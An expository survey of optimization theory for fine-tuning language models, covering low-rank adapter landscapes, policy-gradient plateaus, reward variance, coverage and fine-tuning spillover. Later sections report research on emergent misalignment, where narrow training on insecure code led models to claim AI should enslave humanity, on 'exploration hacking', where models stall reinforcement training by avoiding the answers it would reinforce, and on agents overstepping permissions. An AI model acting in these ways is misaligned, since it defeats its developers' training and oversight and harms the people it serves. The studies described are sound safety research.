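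The threshold is too high for text generation. In the example with 25.6 billion scores, it is a rank of 226,274, while an adapter of rank 4,096 can already represent every possible change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Counting only the 200,000 target tokens would reduce the threshold to 632, but the proof must count all 128,000 scores at each position because the loss gradient involves all of them. Adapters for text generation may still be free of traps, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

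### Nonlinear networks

More recent theorems do not use the linearization. In *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that, when everything before an adapted layer is frozen, the loss depends on the update T only through the product TH, where H contains the layer's inputs. Two updates with the same product give the same predictions on the training data. With weight decay, at least one best update therefore always has limited rank. For the query matrix of an attention head, for example, that rank never has to exceed the head's dimension, which is 128 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

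This shows that a good adapter exists, but not that training reaches it. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues also prove that for every rank of two or more, there are smooth, non-convex losses with a trap at zero update. Their construction works even when the update is a single number, so an adapter can represent every possible update and still be trapped. Near zero, the weight-decay penalty for a small change exceeds any reduction in loss it brings, and the better solution lies further away. A trap there would be a problem in practice because adapter training starts from zero update.

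A theorem about nonlinear networks therefore needs some assumption about curvature. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, make three assumptions:

- With weight decay, full fine-tuning has a best update of some rank r*, no larger than the adapter's rank r.
- Among updates of rank at most r within a distance D of the best one, the loss curves upwards towards the best update with a strength of at least α, which is positive.
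- In the same region, the curvature in the directions an adapter can move is at most β.

A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one components whose sizes are its singular values. Suppose training ends within distance D of the best update, at a point with zero gradient and no downward curvature. If β is less than 2α, the point is a global minimum. Otherwise, it is either a global minimum or a bad solution that uses all r components of the adapter. In a bad solution, the update is far from the best one, and its smallest component is at least 2α/β times the size of its r*-th largest component.

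Kim and colleagues call the second outcome failing "loudly", because a developer can detect it from the rank and size of the update. They argue that it is also unlikely, because training starts with an update of zero, weight decay favours low rank, and the best solution should be small, given that fine-tuning changes the model only a little. This part of the argument is informal, since the mathematical results on weight decay either cover simpler networks or show only that the limit of training is approximately low-rank.

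Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, show that extra rank can make up for uneven curvature. They measure the unevenness by

d = (β − α) / (β + α)

which is 0 if the curvature is the same in all relevant directions and approaches 1 as the weakest curvature approaches zero. For one adapted matrix with weight decay, there are no traps if

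r / r* > (2d / (1 − d))²

Their α and β must bound the curvature in every direction of rank up to r + r*, at all points on the line between a candidate solution and the best one. Substituting the definition of d simplifies the right-hand side to (β/α − 1)²:

| d | β/α | r/r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 9 |

So if the best update has rank 2 and d = 0.5, the adapter needs a rank of at least 9. The stronger guarantee of Kim and colleagues requires β to be less than 2α, so it ends at the first row.

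But d may increase with r, because a higher rank adds directions in which the bounds α and β must hold. Zhang and colleagues therefore state their rank rule for cases where the same bounds hold at every rank considered.

They also examine how the training data determine d under cross-entropy. The curvature in a direction depends on how strongly the examples respond to a change along it, how uncertain the model's predictions are, and a term from the network's nonlinearity. Confident predictions contribute little curvature. If the most likely token has probability 0.99, the weight on the response is at most about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for an even split between two tokens. Repeating similar examples strengthens directions that already have strong curvature but not the weak ones. By this account, a safety dataset of mostly near-identical requests that the model already confidently refuses would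 leave d high.

### Measurements on real models

The main experiments behind these theorems used classification tasks and fairly small models, so they do not test whether the assumptions hold for long answers from a large chat model. They still give some idea of how strong the assumptions are.

The low-rank assumption depends heavily on weight decay. Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and found that, without weight decay, the solution's highest rank across the adapted matrices was 749 out of a possible 768. It fell to 107 with a weight decay of 0.001, to 5 with 0.005 and to 3 with 0.01. When they fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, a weight decay of 0.003 reduced the rank from 752 to 4. They extended their theorem to approximately low-rank solutions, but a rank of 749 is far above what a typical adapter can represent.

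They estimated the curvature from 1,000 random samples at each adapter rank, with a penalty of 0.01 and a distance D of 5, and reported the matrix with the worst ratio. The last two columns below apply the two theorems to their estimates:

| Adapter rank r | β/α | Relative size of the smallest component in a bad solution (2α/β) | r/r* needed to exclude traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | at least 0.25 | above 49 |
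| 16 | 18.7 | at least 0.11 | above 313 |
| 32 | 320.8 | at least 0.006 | above about 102,000 |
| 64 | α is negative | no guarantee | no guarantee |

All the ratios are far above 2, so Kim and colleagues' theorem allows bad solutions at every rank they measured. At rank 8, such a solution would be easy to notice, since its smallest component would be at least a quarter the size of component r*. At rank 32, the smallest component could be less than a hundredth of that size, so the solution might be much harder to notice. The true ratios are probably even higher than these estimates, because random samples can miss the directions with the weakest and strongest curvature.

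Zhang and colleagues' rank rule does not help at these ratios. If r* were 3, as on SST-2 with the same penalty, and the curvature ratio stayed at 8.0, the adapter would need a rank of about 150, but the curvature assumption already fails at rank 64. The comparison is rough because the two papers define α and β differently, though Zhang and colleagues' definition covers more directions at each point and would probably give a larger ratio.

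Kim and colleagues also deliberately caused a failure by training a rank-8 adapter on SST-2 from a large random starting point. Training ended at a solution with high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy. Starting from zero, as is standard, led to a good solution, and smaller random starts also avoided the bad one. Bad solutions therefore seem to exist in real adapter landscapes, but ordinary training did not reach them.

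Zhang and colleagues varied the adapter's rank while fine-tuning one query matrix of MPNet, a small language model, on MNLI. Raising the rank from 4 to 256 lowered the validation loss from 0.850 to 0.775. The same change in an image model trained on CIFAR-100 lowered it only from 1.230 to 1.224. They also measured more favourable local curvature where the higher-rank runs ended. But a higher rank also lets the adapter represent more updates and may speed up training, so the lower loss is not good evidence that the low-rank runs were in traps.

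They also changed only how the examples were spread across groups with similar gradients, keeping the number of examples and labels fixed. An even spread gave the best accuracy overall, and its advantage shrank as the rank increased. This fits the theory, though more varied data could improve accuracy for other reasons.

Nguyen-Chi and colleagues tested the largest of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by adapting a query block of one attention head in layers 7 and 8. On three tasks, ranks below their estimated threshold gave clearly higher training losses. Ranks at or above it gave nearly identical loss curves that approached the loss of full fine-tuning. The landscape may still contain traps, but these runs did not end in any that noticeably raised the loss.

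None of these theorems guarantees a useful training speed. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the tangent kernel of RoBERTa-base adapters on 32 training examples and found that its smallest eigenvalue was "almost always close to zero". In one of their set-ups, the adapters had 36,864 parameters, more than 1,000 per example, so a shortage of parameters was not the cause. With such a kernel, the minimum training speed guaranteed by the PL* condition would be close to zero. Training can still lower the loss quickly in directions with larger eigenvalues, but errors in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues may persist for a long time even if the landscape has no traps.

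## Reinforcement learning: no traps but long plateaus

In reinforcement learning, the model gets no correct answer to copy. Training makes those of its own answers that earn a high reward more likely. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, which for a single prompt is

J = Σ π(y) · r(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers y, π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) is its reward.

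The expected reward J is linear in the probabilities. Whenever the model gives some probability to an answer that isn't the best, shifting a little of it to the best answer raises J. So J has no traps as a function of the probabilities.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, equal to β times the KL divergence between the two. The penalty creates no traps either, because it is convex in the probabilities, but it changes the best policy. If good answers earn 1 and all others 0, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a good answer by exp(1/β). If good answers start at a probability of 0.001, the best policy gives them about 96% of the time with β = 0.1 but only 13% with β = 0.2, so even perfect training with the larger β would leave the model giving mostly bad answers.

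Training changes parameters, not probabilities directly. In the simplest model, each answer has its own score θ(y), and the probabilities are the softmax of these scores. Policy gradient methods follow an estimate of the gradient of J, which in this model is

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − J)

Every π(y) is positive when the scores are finite, so these slopes can all be zero only if every answer has the same reward. But each slope is proportional to the probability of its answer, so training barely raises the score of an answer that the model almost never gives, even if its reward is high.

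A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers, so the absence of traps carries over only if the transversality condition holds, which here means that some small parameter change can shift probability towards better answers.

### Two answers

Suppose there are only two answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. Let z again be the good answer's lead in score, so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and J = p. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, z changes at the rate

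dz/dt = p(1 − p) = 1 / (eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each unit of z therefore takes eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ units of time. Integrating from the starting value z₀ to 0, where p is one half, gives

T = e^(−z₀) − e^(z₀) − 2z₀

If p starts at 0.001, then z₀ = −ln 999 ≈ −6.91, and T ≈ 999 + 14 = 1,013.

Supervised fine-tuning on the good answer minimizes −log p instead. The rate is now 1 − p = 1/(1 + eᶻ), and the time is

T = 1 − e^(z₀) − z₀ ≈ 7.9

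As in the earlier saturation example, the logarithm cancels the small factor p. With the policy gradient, about 900 of the 1,013 time units pass before p reaches 1%, so a plot of the reward would stay flat for a long stretch and then climb steeply.

Methods in current use fall between these cases. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the original policy gradient method, REINFORCE, maximizes p, while the popular method GRPO maximizes something close to arcsin √p. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group. The same calculation for all three objectives gives:

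| Objective | Rate of change of z | Time from p = 0.001 to ½ | Time from p = 0.000001 to ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | p(1 − p) | 1,013 | about 1,000,000 |
| arcsin √p (roughly GRPO) | ½√(p(1 − p)) | 126 | 4,000 |
| log p (supervised) | 1 − p | 7.9 | 14.8 |

A larger step size would shorten all the times in a given row by the same factor, so the growth from one column to the next matters more than the individual numbers. For small p, the time grows like 1/p for REINFORCE, 1/√p for GRPO and log(1/p) for supervised training.

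These times assume exact gradients, but in practice developers estimate the gradient from sampled answers. If all answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward, the group contributes no reward signal. For groups of G answers, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes. With a success rate of p = 0.001 and G = 8, that is 99.2% of groups. The KL penalty still acts on such prompts and dominates the update, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), so it holds the model near its starting point. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes real training runs in which hard prompts stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solved.

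*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the expected reward as the first term in a series for log p, and adds further terms as the number of samples grows. With 100 terms, the gradient at p = 0.001 is about 95 times as large as with one. But the model still has to generate the samples, and only about one in a thousand is a good answer. Supervised training is fast because the training data already contains the good answer.

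### What the convergence theorems cover

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that softmax policy gradient converges to the best policy. The proof covers tasks with many states, such as the stages of a conversation, and a choice of actions in each. It assumes exact gradients, small steps, a separate score for every action in every state, and a positive chance of starting from each state. It does not establish how fast the policy converges.

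Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied one. For a single prompt, they proved

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(y*) · (J* − J)

where y* is the best answer and J* its reward. This resembles the PL* condition, but the factor in front is the current probability of the best answer, and it can get very small. They derived that after t steps the remaining gap is at most about 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point during training.

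An example with three answers, worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, shows how much c can matter. Training that started from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the best policy after 100 steps. When Mei and colleagues swapped the first two probabilities, getting that close took more than 7,000 steps. In that run, the second-best answer's score at first rose more than four times as fast as the best answer's, because the model gave the second-best answer more often. Once the second-best answer dominated, the average reward was about 0.9, so the best answer was only 0.1 better than average.

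Plateaus can be much worse in tasks with many steps. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities of whole answers, but each of those is a product of the probabilities of its steps, so the objective can be extremely flat, like the product uvw discussed earlier. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the right action has probability below ¼ everywhere, the gradient for a chain of 600 steps is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹. Some higher derivatives are also exponentially small in long chains, so methods that use curvature to leave saddles don't help. The parameters here are the action probabilities, so the softmax does not cause this flatness.

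Starting with equal probabilities for all actions is no protection either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task with at most three actions per state on which the number of steps grows as

|S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

Here |S| is the number of states, c is a constant, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards count. The task is a chain in which each key state can be learned only after earlier ones. The learning time for a state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 training steps, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the state two places after that at least about 5.6 million.

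Li and colleagues designed this task to be hard, as Du and colleagues did with their series of saddles, so it shows what the convergence theorem allows, not what usually happens. A variant called natural policy gradient avoids the problem by rescaling the gradient, but its exact form requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every parameter, which is impractical for a language model.

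### Vanishing gradients in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound that doesn't require a separate score for each answer. For any model that produces tokens through a softmax, and any prompt,

‖∇J‖ ≤ C · s^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers, and C depends on the answer length and the size of the Jacobian. If nearly all the answers that the model is likely to give are equally bad, s is close to zero and so is the gradient. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of a whole batch, don't solve this because the affected prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

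In tests with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, three of the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark had many prompts with low average reward and almost no spread in reward. One was NarrativeQA, where the model must answer questions about a text, but the pretrained model often continued the text instead. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and how much its reward changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews with few such prompts, the correlation was 0.72 for both.

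Poor sampling could also explain these results, since a model that never produces a good answer gives the algorithm no useful samples for estimating the gradient. Razin and colleagues therefore ran classification experiments with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained each network on several random labels per example and then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among the pretrained ones. On those examples, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning takes time of order at least 1/s², compared with ln(1/s) for supervised training. This is consistent with the two-answer calculation, where s² = p(1 − p).

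### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. If a reward model gives the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.50, it ranks the pair correctly, but the slope is a hundredth of what it would be with rewards of 1 and 0. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 then takes about 1,330 time units instead of 13.

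A larger step size would fix this example, but not the slow training that results when a reward model separates answers the model never gives and scores all its likely answers nearly the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the reward under the starting model. They also proved, for models with a separate score per answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast.

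They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a strong existing reward model standing in for human judgement. All reward models had the same overall scale:

| Reward model | Variance under the starting model | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
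| The stand-in for human judgement | 0.256 | 100% |
| The stand-in, with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the stand-in. The gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, though these correlations come from only six reward models.

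The reward model's accuracy still matters. With enough training on an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, because the language model learns to exploit the errors. Reward variance also depends on the language model as much as on the reward model, so a reward model that trained one assistant well may give another almost no signal.

### Coverage

Whether reinforcement learning gets off a plateau depends largely on how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Researchers call this coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures it against a source of good answers, such as the training data. Coverage is good when, for a given number N, only a small share of the source's answers are at least N times less likely under the model than under the source.

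They proved that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that samples N answers and keeps the best. The corresponding claim for policy gradients has less theoretical support. They also showed that next-token training tends to produce good coverage, though a lower loss doesn't always mean better coverage. In one of their experiments, on a graph-reasoning task, the model's fit to the data kept improving while its coverage got worse. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore start reinforcement learning with worse coverage.

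Other work shows that poor coverage makes more than one algorithm inefficient. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses a coverage coefficient to prove a lower bound on the number of samples that a broad class of methods needs. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that, when only the final outcome earns a reward, the number of reward checks scales inversely with the starting model's likelihood of a correct answer. For an answer of 20 steps with two equally likely choices at each, only one of them correct, that likelihood is about one in a million.

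Good coverage at the start may not be enough, because training changes it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which coverage starts good but worsens as the reward rises. Reaching and staying within ε of the best reward then takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, with or without a KL penalty. The example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 shows a mild form of this, in which the second-best answer crowds out the best.

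Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied coverage directly. The task was to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only if the whole quotation appeared. They trained each model as it came and after supervised training on the quotation:

| Model | Unmodified: before → after RL | With demonstrations: before → after RL |
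|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

Qwen2-7B spent about 40 steps on a plateau before it improved. Despite its size, the largest model failed completely because it never produced the quotation.

There doesn't seem to be a universal threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model started at 3.9% and stalled near 10%. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for intermediate steps, the same model reached 92%. Partial credit also raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50% on the quotation. The low starting probability was therefore an obstacle only when the reward was all-or-nothing.

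### Supplying the missing answers

Giving partial credit requires a reward that measures progress, which may be hard to define for good judgement or honesty. Demonstrations are often simpler. In Razin and colleagues' 2023 experiments on NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a reward of 0.10, and higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied answers did not raise it. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. When the supervised stage used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, the final reward was still 96% of that reached with the full supervised stage.

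Safety researchers use the same order. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) begins with light supervised training on reasoning about 1,000 harmful prompts. The demonstrations don't have to be perfectly safe, as long as they contain ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning can amplify. This stage ends early to keep the model's answers varied, because reinforcement learning has little to select from once a model has settled on one kind of answer.

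Developers can also help the model during reinforcement learning. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a stronger model's correct answers on prompts where every sampled answer failed. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the model hints on some attempts, and proves that, for a fixed total number of attempts, this makes at least one success more likely exactly when a hinted attempt succeeds more often than an unhinted one. If hinted attempts succeed 20% of the time and unhinted ones 0.1%, four of each include a success 59% of the time, compared with 0.8% for eight unhinted attempts.

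Another option is to change the objective. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can succeed, fall back to a safe default or make an error. If the model starts with a low chance of success, ordinary policy gradient gets stuck where the model almost always falls back or almost always makes errors. The paper describes these as traps, though by Agarwal and colleagues' theorem they are plateaus that exact gradients would eventually leave. The paper's modified objective keeps the gradient from vanishing there, and moves the model first from error to fallback, then towards success.

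### Safety behaviour that the model rarely shows

Reinforcement learning may therefore fail in practice to teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows, even if it could in principle. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request once in 100,000 attempts, and a developer rewards refusals. If the model's answers are sampled in groups of eight, only about one group in 12,500 contains a refusal. Safety training often has to reverse an existing behaviour, which Razin and colleagues name as a typical cause of vanishing gradients.

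Reinforcement learning can reinforce a behaviour much more easily when it is already common. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) penalizes agents for overstepping their permissions while they work. The starting model completed a restricted task safely in 72.9% of attempts, and training with the penalty raised this to 91.7%. Training on the task reward without the penalty lowered it to 25.0%.

Average figures can hide a gap in coverage. If the right response to a rare emergency makes up one in 10,000 good answers, a model that never gives it still covers 99.99% of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) deliberately creates such a gap by removing some high-risk cases from a medical model's demonstrations. The model performs well overall but rarely does the right thing in those cases. If it still does so occasionally, reinforcement learning can in principle repair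 the gap, but according to the paper, training may not favour the missing behaviour.

A model might also stall such training by avoiding the answers that the training is meant to reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Exploration Hacking* with models they had fine-tuned to do so.

Training reaches a second plateau when the model almost always behaves well. In the two-answer example, going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes about 9,000 time units, nearly nine times as long as going from 0.1% to 50%. Supervised training is no faster here, because its slope also approaches zero. Developers can get a stronger signal by training on prompts where the model fails about half the time, but only for failures they already know how to provoke.

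## Which behaviour training reaches

Even in a landscape without traps, a low loss shows only that a model fits its training examples. Many different models can fit them equally well, so the loss alone doesn't determine how a safety-trained model responds to other prompts.

### Many fits for the same examples

The model in the earlier example has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 200,000 target tokens. If training ends with each target token at a probability of 0.99, and the gradients of those probabilities are linearly independent, the weights that give exactly these probabilities form a surface with 7,999,800,000 dimensions. The training loss is the same everywhere on that surface, but the model's answers to other prompts can vary.

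The rank condition that excludes traps also lets outputs on unseen prompts vary independently of the training outputs. If the Jacobian still has full rank after a row is added for the output on one unseen prompt, some small change to the weights moves that output and leaves every training output where it was. The unseen output is tied to the training outputs only if its row is a linear combination of theirs. Therefore, if training can steer a model freely on any list of prompts, the model's behaviour on half the list doesn't determine its behaviour on the other half.

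*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) reaches a similar result in a much more abstract economic model. A principal trains an agent in some situations and hopes that the agent's underlying bias will change in the rest. If that bias can be any function of the situation, the training has no value outside the trained situations. If the possible biases are limited and known, training does generalize, and the best policy over-corrects by prescribing more in the trained situations than the principal would otherwise want.

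For a neural network, the limits on which behaviour training reaches come from the pretrained weights, the choice of examples and how gradient descent selects one of the many solutions that fit those examples.

### Predicting the answer to an unseen prompt

Gradient descent changes the weights only along the gradients of the training outputs. If the model is roughly linear near its pretrained weights, as it can be for small adjustments, the whole change is a weighted sum of those gradients. Its effect on a new prompt x depends on how far the gradient for x overlaps with each of them, which is what the tangent kernel measures. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues accordingly write the fine-tuned function as a weighted sum of kernel values. With squared error and training until the fit is exact, the prediction is

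f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

Here f₀(x) is the model's output on the new prompt x before fine-tuning, and k(x) lists the kernel entries between x and each training prompt. K is the tangent kernel of the training prompts, and y − f₀ lists the model's errors on those prompts before fine-tuning.

Suppose the output is a refusal score, with 0 for full compliance and 1 for a clear refusal. A developer trains on a single dangerous request, which starts at 0.1 and has a target of 1, so the error is 0.9. Scale the kernel so that this request has an overlap of 1 with itself, and consider two unseen prompts, A and B, that also start at 0.1:

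| Prompt | Overlap with the training prompt | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 |

If B is a rewording of the dangerous request, this is the generalization the developer hoped for. If B is a harmless question that uses similar words, the model now refuses it by mistake. If A is the same dangerous request in another language, the training has hardly changed the model's response to it. The training loss is zero in all three cases.

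Other weights fit the training prompt just as well. Suppose the model has two parameters, with gradients of (1, 0) for the training prompt, (0.2, 0.98) for A and (0.9, 0.44) for B. Any weight change of the form (0.9, s) gives the training prompt a score of 1. With s = −0.18, A's score stays at 0.1, and with s = 0.73 it rises to about 1. Gradient descent leaves s at 0 because the training prompt's gradient has no second component, and this is the smallest weight change that fits the prompt.

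The developer could add B to the training set as a harmless request with a target of 0. Because the two prompts are so similar, the weights must then move 2.3 units instead of 0.9. In a model with more parameters, another prompt, C, might have an overlap of 0.2 with the dangerous request and none with B. Training would raise C from 0.1 to 0.28 without B in the training set, and to 1.14 with it. Teaching the model a fine distinction can thus have large effects on prompts only loosely related to either example.

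### Why local edits spill over

Researchers call unintended changes of this kind fine-tuning spillover. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves a lower bound on it, defining spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs over some population of other prompts. The key quantity is the tangent-space overlap γ. Its square, γ², is the smallest average squared change in those outputs that a weight change of length 1 can cause, if the weight change is a combination of the training gradients.

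For a linear model the proof is short. Let r be the length of the list of initial training errors and σ the largest singular value of the training Jacobian. One unit of weight change moves the training outputs by at most σ, so removing the errors takes a change of at least r/σ. Gradient descent makes this change out of training gradients, so each unit of it moves the other outputs by at least γ in the root-mean-square sense. Therefore

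spillover ≥ ½ (γ r / σ)²

In the example with one training prompt, σ = 1, r = 0.9 and γ² is the average of 0.2² and 0.9², or 0.425. The bound is 0.172, which equals the actual spillover because a single training gradient gives only one direction to move in.

The bound holds even when a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. The penalty may shorten the path, but any path that fits the examples has to cover the distance r/σ in directions that also affect other prompts. For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove the same bound up to a constant, if the initial errors are small enough for the linear approximation to stay accurate.

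The theorem has important limits. Because γ measures the least disruptive direction, it tends to shrink as the training set grows, and a single direction that does not affect the other prompts reduces the bound to zero. The proof covers squared error but not cross-entropy, and it applies only to the fit that gradient descent finds. In the two-parameter model, for example, s = −0.18 fits the training prompt without changing A, but nothing steers gradient descent to that fit unless A is part of the training. The bound also gives only the size of the change, which can be good or bad, and safety training relies on good spillover whenever it improves behaviour on prompts that nobody trained on.

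Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer. They drew inputs from two populations, each close to a random six-dimensional subspace, and varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. After pretraining on 5,000 examples from both populations, they changed the labels of a few examples from the first, fine-tuned on those and measured how much the outputs changed on the second. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change in the linear model rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The two populations are the same when all six directions are shared, so the results there reflect ordinary generalization, and the increase at partial overlap is more interesting.

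In another test, the second population lay further from the fine-tuning examples, and the spillover grew. This refutes the idea that distance protects a prompt, though it is unsurprising for the linear model, whose response grows in proportion to the size of the input. A penalty on weight movement made the attention model's weights move much less, but substantial spillover remained when the overlap was large. These are toy models, and Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that only a more detailed study could confirm the mechanism in language models.

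### Emergent misalignment

The most striking spillover in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it in early 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Then they asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. With a newer model, GPT-4.1, the rate was around 50%.

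In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. One reason may be the size of the training errors. When the user asks for insecure code, the model already assigns it a high probability, so training barely changes the weights. When nobody has asked for it, the same code is much less probable, and the correction is much larger.

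Later work has made the effect easier to produce and study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters, and training a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

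The same paper then added a vector for honesty, extracted from the original model, to the fine-tuned model's activations. Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, above the original model's score, and the misaligned rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%. So fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's internal representation of honesty, but restoring honesty removed only about half of the misalignment.

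Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether training on bad advice had got stuck in a poor minimum with a better-behaved one nearby. They found no strong runs with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, did find a better-behaved solution, but only by changing the objective. They penalized the model for changing its answers outside medicine, which produced a model that gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally. For a weight change of a given size, however, the broadly misaligned solution had a lower training loss, and it was also less sensitive to small disturbances.

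Both models fit the bad advice, so the general one is not a trap. It requires less change to the weights, and gradient descent tends towards fits that need little change. We would expect this from the kernel formula if the gradients for "give harmful medical advice" and "be harmful" overlap strongly, and there is some direct evidence that they do. Zhang and colleagues found moderate to high overlap between the shifts that fine-tuning caused in the model's activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning also helped predict which evaluation prompts would later get worse answers. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI identified an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" that grew stronger in misaligned models.

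The geometry relates the size of the change to the overlap, but it doesn't explain why pretraining tied insecure code to hostility towards humans. The most likely explanation is that the same sort of character would show both in the pretraining text. Behaviour unrelated to misalignment can spread too. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

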